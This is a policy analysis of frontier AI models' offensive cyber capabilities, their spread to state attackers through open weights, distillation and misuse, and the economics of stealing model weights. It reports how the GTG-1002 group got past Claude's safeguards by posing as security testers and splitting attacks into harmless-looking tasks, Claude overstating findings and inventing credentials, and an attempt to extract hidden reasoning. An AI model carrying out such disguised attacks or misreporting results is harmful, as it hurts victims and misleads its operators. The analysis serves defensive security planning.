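Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published its technical account the same day. In that account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic said that within a few weeks it had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and every major web browser.

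Some of these flaws had gone unnoticed for decades. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* lists a 27-year-old bug that could crash OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a common video-processing tool. It also lists a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that isolates programs on a shared computer from one another. Such flaws matter to AI laboratories because the laboratories rent most of their hardware from cloud companies, which use this software to separate their customers.

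The change in exploit results is even larger. Anthropic's researchers tested Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on the same vulnerabilities in part of the Firefox browser (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*). Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Autonomously Finds and Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's findings. The summary also reports that people without security expertise could ask Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities and leave it to search overnight.

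*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to combine flaws into a complete attack. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said it could not protect its weights from a state that attacks with new chains of zero-days. Building such chains used to require rare specialists, but Anthropic's own model can now do much of that work.

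Anthropic has an interest in making its product look powerful. When it published its account, more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so outsiders could check very few of them. Later reviews under Project Glasswing support the main claim but not every severity rating.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that some sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That makes Mythos Preview less exceptional, but it also means that two companies had reached the same level by May. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that cyber skill increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. If so, any company that builds a strong general model will probably make it good at cyberattacks too, even without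 intending to.

### From a weak network to a better protected one

In the April test, Mythos Preview attacked a cyber range named The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. The objective is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The attacker starts with network access, and the institute planted a route for it to find.

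A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May. It was also the first model to complete the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 later nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, leaving little room to measure further progress on that range.

The AI Security Institute spent five months on a harder test, Zero Energy, which it built with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the models had to gain administrative control of its research systems. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that no way in was deliberately planted. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed,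 according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

| Model | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average, no complete run | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 of 32 steps on average, 3 of 10 runs complete | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 6 of 10 runs complete | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs complete | – |
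| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nearly complete | No successful run |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | All 11 finished runs successful |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | All 12 runs successful |

GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. The institute had never seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

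A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold but no login credentials. The institute had also switched off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work well in the simulation. It plans to test an outside start and an existing foothold separately in the next version. A foothold is a plausible starting point for a state attacking a laboratory, because the state can get one through a bribed employee or a careless contractor.

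The institute calls Zero Energy hardened, and the network had automated protection on its machines and signed or encrypted internal traffic. A fully hardened network would also have current patches and staff who respond to intrusions, but Zero Energy's patches dated from before September and nobody was monitoring the network. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

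Even with these limits, the NCSC thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. It advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which would include RAND's feasibility scores from 2024.

### How small gains add up over a chain

A model can improve steadily at individual steps and still go quite suddenly from failing whole attacks to completing them. Suppose that each step succeeds with the same probability p, that the steps are independent and that one failure ends the attempt. For a chain of n steps:

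Chance of completing the chain = pⁿ

| Success per step | Average steps completed out of 32 | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

In this model, raising the success rate per step from 80 to 90 per cent halves the failures at each step but barely changes the number of successful attacks. Raising it from 90 to 98 per cent increases successful attacks from one in thirty to one in two. An increase of only about two percentage points per step, from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent, doubles the share of completed runs from three in ten to six in ten.

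Real results follow the pattern only roughly. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which would imply a success rate of about 95 per cent per step and two complete runs in ten, but it completed none. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which would imply between four and five complete runs, but it completed three. This is probably because some steps are much harder than others, so models tend to get stuck in the same places. Such uneven difficulty can make progress even more sudden, because a model that learns to pass one difficult step may be able to complete much of the rest.

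### A jump within one or two generations

On several measures, offensive capability jumped from one model to the next. OpenAI's score on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Mythos Preview wrote about 90 times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time on Zero Energy, while its successor succeeded in every run it finished.

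Gains are smaller on measures of individual skills. Mythos Preview completed about 40 per cent more steps than Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent on single challenges in both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 and 85 per cent, so it was already good at most of these skills. The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

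The claim of a jump is therefore right about complete attacks, which are what a laboratory has to fear, but exaggerated if it means that the underlying skills appeared suddenly. A laboratory also can't rely on a new model name to signal an increase in capability. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, but the newer one completed twice as many runs of The Last Ones. Chance could easily explain that difference, since each version had only ten attempts, but only the newer version completed Cooling Tower.

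### Budgets, the general trend and missing defenders

One objection is that the institute gives models generous budgets, up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. More tokens let a model try again after a failure, so a model that looks weak on a small budget may be dangerous on a large one. In the calculation above, a second independent try at every step raises the success rate per step from 90 to 99 per cent and the chance of completing all 32 steps from 3.4 to 72 per cent.

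But these budgets are modest for an attacker. A median run costs $168, so the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur would pay for five successful attacks on Zero Energy, and the $10 million budget of a standard state operation would pay for nearly 60,000. Money is therefore unlikely to hold a state back, but lack of access might, because the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off and the public versions have them on. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and expects better software around the models, larger budgets or human guidance to improve the results.

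General measures of AI capability have not jumped in the way cyber results have. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen fairly steadily since 2024. A complete attack is a chain of steps that must all succeed, so steady gains at each step are enough to produce sudden gains in complete attacks. This is a better explanation than the one sceptics can offer, that if cyber skill is a by-product of general progress, the jump might just reflect the choice of tests. The steady index is still useful evidence against a hidden acceleration in AI as a whole, but it offers laboratories little reassurance, because the next long chain could become feasible without any change in the general trend.

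The lack of active defenders is a more serious gap. Small chances of detection compound over a long attack, just as small gains in an attacker's reliability do. If security staff have a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each step, a model that succeeds at 98 per cent of the steps completes a 32-step attack only 10 per cent of the time instead of 52 per cent. The NCSC says the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

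Irregular's results support the same conclusion. On challenges that test how well a model avoids detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent, so this skill hardly improved while the others approached the maximum. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI nevertheless rates the model as Critical, its highest level of cyber risk, because with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. These findings are consistent if the model can break into many well-protected systems but not the best-defended ones.

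A security team's protection depends on how much the team can see, and Anthropic's monitoring still has gaps. A state could also have its own operators handle the steps where stealth matters most and use a model only to find the flaws and write the exploits. The institute did not measure how much its models could help a human attacker, so the Zero Energy results may be of little use in judging the combination of human operators and AI that a laboratory is most likely to face.

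## How frontier cyber capability reaches state attackers

The models that broke into Zero Energy had their cyber safeguards switched off, and OpenAI does not offer such versions to foreign intelligence services. A service can try to get around the safeguards on the commercial version, download an open-weight model, or use models from developers in its own country. Those developers can train their models on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its use by a given state, and it depends on the route.

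| Route | Rough delay after a frontier release | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a commercial model | Days to weeks | The developer's safeguards, and its power to cut off the user |
| Open-weight models | Four to seven months, perhaps longer for complete attacks | The models are still poor at writing exploits |
| A state's own developers | Seven to eight months for China | Chips, money and talent |
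| Distillation | Up to about two months | The American model may refuse to give the answers that matter |

The delays for commercial misuse and distillation are inferences from a few cases.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a state misusing a commercial model. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group was using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

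The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as finding flaws, writing exploits, trying stolen credentials and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets, decided when to move from scouting to attack and approved what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one person could approve the work of about two dozen copies of Claude at once.

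The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside security researchers doubted that the campaign had been as autonomous as Anthropic claimed, and the company gave them little to check. It named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would help other defenders recognise the group. It inferred Claude's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests but did not show the calculation. Several operations per second are good evidence that software was driving the attack, but not that it achieved much, since many of those operations could have been useless. Anthropic also had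 a commercial reason to stress the model's abilities, and it ended its account by recommending Claude to defenders, though few companies would invent a case in which spies had fooled their product.

### Commercial models: fast but exposed

Chinese organisations can reach a new American model almost immediately. The developer MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, according to a US government advisory described in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Just Security reports that Anthropic found three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many accounts could pass as ordinary customers.

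Getting an account with an AI company is easier than getting its models to help with an attack. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that American companies have had mixed success in detecting and preventing misuse, and that they have to balance prevention against easy access to their products. The companies also hold back some of their strongest models, but outsiders got into one of these, Mythos Preview, on the day it was announced.

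State attackers who use a commercial model let its developer see what they are doing. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it found them and spent ten days mapping the campaign. An intelligence service that wanted to steal Anthropic's model weights would risk exposing the plan if it used Claude to prepare the theft. Intelligence services will probably prefer models that run on their own machines for their most secret operations.

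### Open-weight models: four to seven months

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where no developer can monitor it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed models. An open model's lag is the time between its release and that of the closed model it matches.

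Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by five months on the short tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest model at the time, so DeepSeek's lag on long attacks is more than seven months.

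UK AISI regards the evidence from its cyber ranges as weaker because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than they appear. The more serious limit is that every closed model in the comparison came out before Mythos Preview. The institute warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump in capability seen with Mythos Preview.

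Other estimates fall in a similar range. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of a separate study, gives a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model. For general capability, Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, since January 2026. Its previous estimate was three months, so its estimate of the gap rose slightly while the institute's fell. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months.

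A lag of a few months matters more when the frontier moves quickly:

Open model's time horizon ÷ frontier time horizon = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

If the length of the tasks that frontier models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the institute's figure, a model four months behind the frontier can handle tasks about 55 per cent as long as the frontier model can, and one seven months behind about 36 per cent. A state would then have a model clearly weaker than the best American laboratory's, but stronger than any the laboratory had a year earlier.

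### Kimi K3

A newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, gives the first hint of whether the lag persisted after the jump in April. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026 and has since published its weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests by the British institute and its American counterpart.

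Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, just over three months after Anthropic announced the first model to complete it. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, one more than Opus 4.6, which was about five months older. The best American models averaged 28.5.

Writing exploits was much harder for Kimi K3. The two institutes gave models 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best American models managed to run code of their choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The zero score shows that Kimi K3 had not caught up, but not how many months behind it was. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

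This result is somewhat reassuring for a laboratory worried about new chains of zero-days, but probably not for long. If the four-to-seven-month lag also held for the models that broke into Zero Energy, open-weight models of similar ability would arrive in roughly the first half of 2027. Even with twice the lag, they would arrive well before a laboratory that started its SL5 build-out in 2026 could finish.

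### National developers and distillation

The IAPS estimate of seven to eight months covers China's AI ecosystem as a whole. Since Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, China's state attackers have much the same models as everyone else, and may get them earlier if a developer shares one before release. In November 2025, CAISI found that Chinese models still trailed the American leaders but that a growing number of Chinese companies were matching China's best models. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, told a House committee that China is short of capital, talent and chips and so must increasingly compete by illegitimate means.

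Most other states have no developer near the frontier. As long as Chinese companies keep publishing their models' weights, these states can download a strong model the day it is released. If the Chinese government stopped companies from publishing the weights of the most cyber-capable models, these states would fall further behind the frontier, while China's own lag would stay the same.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024 and that distillation was the core of their AI development. The agencies also described "transfer stations", which resell cheap access and hide where requests come from, and systems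 that switch routes when a provider blocks one.

The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that they did not claim the government directed them. SecureWorld adds that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state coordination. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the companies responded to The Next Web.

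Distillation appears to work quickly. Moonshot AI allegedly used 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train its Kimi models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Fable 5 was unreleased in mid-May, when Anthropic used it to rewrite Bun, and Kimi K3 came out in mid-July. If the accusation is right, Moonshot AI needed at most about two months to turn a new American model's answers into a product.

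But a student model learns only from the answers it gets. SecureWorld's list of skills from the advisory includes reasoning, software engineering and mathematics, but not writing exploits, which American developers try to stop their models from doing. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak exploit results. Distilled programming skill should still help an attacker somewhat, because cyber skill comes partly from programming skill.

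The measured lag of the Chinese models already includes any gain from distillation, so the two-month figure should not be subtracted from it. If American companies prevented distillation, the lag might grow. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the US government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories much.

### What a service has to add

Computing power is a minor cost for a single operation. At advertised prices, UK AISI estimated that a full-length run on its cyber range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models it used as a comparison. A state attacker that wants secrecy needs its own chips, but far fewer than a developer needs to train a model.

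Tools are also easy to get. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source security software and wrote code mainly to connect that software to Claude. This work takes time, but perhaps not much. In June 2025, Anthropic found attackers who still directed Claude closely, and by September GTG-1002's operators mostly approved Claude's work.

People are harder to replace. The service needs operators who can tell a real finding from an invented one, and analysts who know which organisation has the secret it wants and what that secret looks like. The service may also need a way into the network.

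How much AI helps also depends on how much the attacker cares about being caught. A group that attacks 30 organisations and is content to breach a handful can let the model run at full speed. But an intelligence service that wants to stay inside a laboratory for months while it copies terabytes of weights has to slow the model down and review its riskier steps, which takes up operator time that AI was supposed to save.

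### Who gains more

The view that weaker attackers gain most has official support. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published on 22 June, the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies warned that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors". They expected frontier models to transform attack and defence within months rather than years. However, the statement is a call to business leaders and does not estimate how quickly any state will catch up. Anthropic also concluded from GTG-1002 that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large-scale attacks, although it described GTG-1002 as well-resourced and professional.

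A leading service has many skilled operators, a stock of zero-days and access built up over decades, while a second-tier service is short of all three. If tactical work takes up half the staff time of an operation and AI does 80 per cent of that work, the operation needs 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 of the original staff time, so the same staff can run 1.67 times as many operations. The table starts from RAND's figure of about 100 standard operations a year for a leading cyber nation. The second-tier figure and all the success rates are invented.

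| Service | Operations a year | Success rate | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-tier, without AI | 6 | 5% | 0.3 |
| Second-tier, with AI | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Leading, without AI | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Leading, with AI | 167 | 50% | 83 |

In this example, the second-tier service's successes increase almost sevenfold, while the leading service's only double. But the leading service gains 43 successes a year, and the second-tier service gains fewer than two. Both sides of the argument can therefore be right, depending on whether they measure each attacker's proportional growth or the total number of break-ins.

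Leading services probably gain more from AI than second-tier services do when attacking an AI laboratory, at least for now. A second-tier service can use AI to find flaws and write exploits, but it still lacks experienced staff to catch the model's mistakes and keep the operation quiet. Irregular found hardly any progress in avoiding detection from one OpenAI model to the next. If models became good at avoiding detection, a second-tier service would no longer need many of the specialists who now set the leading services apart. The leading services' stocks of zero-days may also become less useful as defenders use AI to find and patch old flaws, though their taps and recruited agents would not.

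## Why more capable models are both more worth stealing and more useful for attack

As AI models improve, stealing one becomes both more attractive and easier. A better model has a higher theft value (what a stolen copy is worth to the state that takes it) and provides more offensive uplift (how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it). Rapid progress therefore brings forward both the date when a laboratory needs strong defences and the date when attackers can defeat weak ones.

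### Motive and means

The most capable models are expensive to replace. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are on average more capable than open ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Gekker and colleagues value the research and development behind model weights in the billions and note that a state could turn civilian capabilities to military or intelligence use. Thiergart and colleagues add that even a state with no use for the weights might have reason to sabotage a model, to keep a rival from automating research with it.

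Many of the skills that make a model valuable for research also make it useful for attack. A model that automates AI research has to write and debug code, work for a long time without help and test its ideas by experiment. The models that broke into Zero Energy worked in much the same way.

Offensive uplift is also part of theft value. A thief can use a stolen model against other targets, including the laboratory's next model.

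Attackers rarely have the model they are trying to steal, so they work with models they can already get, which may be several months older. Their motive to steal therefore grows as soon as a laboratory trains a better model, while their ability to attack improves later.

### The attacker's expected gain

A simple formula shows how these changes combine:

Expected gain = pV − C

Here p is the chance that the theft succeeds, V is the theft value and C is the cost of the operation. All the numbers in the table are invented.

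| What changes | p | V | C | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | $1 billion | $100 million | −$50 million |
| Cost only | 5% | $1 billion | $50 million | $0 |
| Chance of success only | 15% | $1 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| Value only | 5% | $3 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| Chance and value | 15% | $3 billion | $100 million | $350 million |
| All three | 15% | $3 billion | $50 million | $400 million |

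Tripling either the chance of success or the value adds $100 million. Tripling both adds $400 million, twice the sum of the separate effects, because the two multiply. Halving the cost adds only $50 million, and even a free operation would add no more than $100 million. A joint rise in value and the chance of success therefore matters most, and it is likely because more capable models are both more worth stealing and more useful for attack.

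Attackers' AI may raise p by strengthening their attacks and by making the defender's AI less effective. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a game-theoretic study, models both effects. In the model, the second arises because attackers aim their AI at the defences in place, for example by training a model to evade a particular intrusion detector. The study is theoretical and does not measure how large either effect is.

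Governments can try to raise C through punishment. Gekker and colleagues list a national deterrence strategy, with sanctions and diplomatic consequences for theft, among the ten most important tasks in AI security. In the last row of the table, the expected penalty would have to reach $400 million to remove the gain. If the thief had an even chance of being punished, the punishment would have to cost $800 million. The US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but has more trouble proving it in public. Gekker and colleagues also warn that declaring AI assets strategic could advertise their value and vulnerability.

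States don't calculate this precisely, and some would accept a financial loss for a strategic advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That could mean that states thought theft was not worth the trouble, tried and failed, or succeeded without anyone noticing.

### A moving target for the build-out

An operation breaks even when p = C ÷ V, so a laboratory can make theft unprofitable by keeping the chance of success below that ratio. In the example, this limit starts at 10 per cent and falls to about 1.7 per cent once the value has tripled and the cost has halved.

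A higher expected return also justifies a bigger operation. A state should spend at most pV, which rises from $50 million to $450 million in the example. RAND's budget ceilings are $10 million for a standard state operation and $1 billion for a top-priority one. If a laboratory builds SL4 to stop standard operations, its newest model may therefore attract an operation of the kind SL5 is meant to stop.

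Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, reach a similar result with a more detailed model. A defender first decides how much to invest in finding flaws and in repairing the damage after a break-in. An attacker sees this and decides how hard to search for a flaw. The attacker gives up if:

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ benefit × search productivity ÷ cost of searching

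The benefit is what the attacker gains per unit of time that the flaw stays usable. If the benefit and the attacker's search productivity both triple while the cost of searching halves, the right-hand side grows 18-fold. A defender who had done just enough to deter the attacker and then did nothing more would face a 76 per cent chance of a break-in.

In Majumdar and Chavan's model, which covers flaws in AI systems generally, a defender can make up for finding flaws slowly by repairing them quickly, because the repair ends the attacker's benefit. This works less well for model weights, since a thief keeps the copy after the laboratory has repaired the flaw, so most of the extra effort would have to go into preventing the theft. Majumdar and Chavan also point out that a defender may find deterrence more expensive than the loss it would prevent. A laboratory is especially likely to reach that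 conclusion if, as Nevo argues, it bears only a fraction of the harm.

The level of security a laboratory needs can rise a long way while it is still building its defences. If theft value doubles every year and the cost of an operation stays the same, the value grows about 11-fold over the 42 months of the illustrative SL5 schedule, and the break-even chance falls from 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent. A laboratory therefore has to plan its security for the models it expects to have when the build-out ends, because security planned for today's model may be too weak by then, even if the work finishes on time.

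A model that warrants SL5 may also exist years before SL5 does. Anthropic thinks automated research is plausible as soon as early 2027, while an SL5 build-out that began in October 2026 would finish in 2030 on the illustrative schedule. Faster AI progress would bring automated research forward much more than it would bring forward the end of the build-out.

### Could research value and cyber skill come apart?

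Benchmark results suggest that most skills rise together, so a model that is excellent at research is probably good at hacking too. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 79.4 per cent of the variation in frontier models' scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the share at 90 per cent for 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

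But the second study also found almost no correlation (0.04) between the programming test HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, which tests difficult general knowledge. The 90 per cent figure excludes MMLU-Pro, so it probably makes the skills look more uniform than they are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise found that a single score predicts most results well, although some models specialise. It cites an analysis that found a second pattern, common in Claude models, of strong programming but weaker vision and mathematics.

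This kind of specialisation does little to separate research ability from hacking ability, because both depend on programming. The gap can be larger when a model has not learned a particular skill. Kimi K3, for example, could complete a simulated network attack but could not write browser exploits. A laboratory might similarly train a research model that is bad at writing exploits.

That would make a stolen copy less useful for attack, but it would not protect the model from theft, because the attacker can break in using any other available model that is good at hacking. Models would become more worth stealing without becoming more useful for attack only if developers across the field held back cyber skill while research skill kept improving.

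### Keeping the best model in-house

A laboratory can delay the help attackers get from AI by not releasing its strongest model. Attackers then have to wait until another developer, perhaps one that publishes its weights, reaches the same level. In the meantime, the laboratory can use the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems.

A more capable model is worth more to a thief even if the laboratory doesn't release it. In the table, the state still expects to gain $50 million if the theft value alone rises. That is far less than $400 million, but without the rise the state would have expected to lose money. Withholding a model may even make it more attractive to steal, because a state cannot buy access to it or train its own models on the withheld model's answers.

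Restricted release is still worthwhile if the laboratory uses the delay. It could gain several months to work on its software, but it needs years for the slowest parts of SL5.

### Stolen weights lose value quickly

A stolen model does not stay at the frontier for long. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Chips have also improved, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) estimates that the two trends together cut the cost of training a model to a given level of performance by a factor of about four each year.

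If the $3 billion in the example consisted entirely of saved training costs, the same weights would be worth $750 million after a year and about $190 million after two. If a theft cost $50 million and had a 15 per cent chance of success, the attacker could expect to gain about $60 million by stealing the year-old model but lose about $20 million by stealing the two-year-old one.

Models become less worth stealing as they age, but this does much less to protect new ones. A state that spends two years getting into a laboratory will take the newest weights it can find, rather than those that existed when it started. If it keeps its access, it can come back for the next model. Ord argued that the value of stealing a model need not rise over time, but only if training stays at roughly the scale of GPT-4 and further gains come from using more computing power to run models. Brass-Gershovich and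 colleagues instead describe training compute for frontier models as growing about fivefold a year.

A stolen model is also worth more than the training costs it saves. A model that can do research could help the thief build its successor before becoming obsolete. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, weights can also reveal some of the methods behind a model, and those methods may remain useful for several generations. A short useful life is therefore a much weaker argument against stealing a model that automates research than against stealing an ordinary commercial model.

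### The thief's computing power

Ord pointed out that a stolen model costs more to run if it depends on long reasoning for each answer. If a model needs 100 times as much computing power per task, the same chips can do only one per cent as many tasks. A thief who wants to use the model as heavily as a leading developer would could spend far more on running it than it cost to train.

A thief needs only a modest number of chips to hack with a stolen model, but would need very large data centres to use it to automate a national research programme or supply a whole economy. A shortage of chips therefore limits the model's value for research and economic use much more than its value for hacking.

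Attackers can also steal computing power. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Financial Times reporting, describes criminals and state-linked groups that break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there at the victims' expense. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said one case involved a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. Attackers could run a few operations on hijacked servers, but they would have trouble running thousands of copies of a frontier model there unnoticed.

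### Cheaper substitutes

A state may not need to steal weights if it can get most of the same capability by downloading an open-weight model or using a domestic one distilled from American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) concluded that distillation significantly shortens development and reduces its cost. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Moonshot AI has denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation.

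Theft is then worth only what it adds to the best substitute:

Expected gain = p(V − S) − C

where S is the value of what the state can get without stealing. With the final numbers in the table, theft stops paying once S exceeds about $2.67 billion, or 89 per cent of the stolen model's value. Substitutes therefore have to be very good to remove the motive. They may already be good enough for many ordinary uses, and this would help to explain why, as Alper reports, few cases of weight theft are known while accusations of distillation are common.

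Laboratories are trying to make distillation harder. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes an attempt in July 2026 to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. More than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests. Some tried to copy the encrypted record of a model's reasoning from one conversation into another and get the model there to decrypt it. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July and closed one of the routes it used. Independent researchers had tested a similar attack on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After the companies acknowledged their report, the researchers found that the attack no longer worked.

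Other routes are harder to close. Foreign buyers can purchase records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Those conversations look like ordinary use to the developer.

Blocking distillation would make theft more attractive. In the example, if S fell from $2.8 billion to $1 billion, the attacker's expected loss of $20 million from theft would become an expected gain of $250 million. A laboratory that blocks distillation therefore also needs to protect its weights better.

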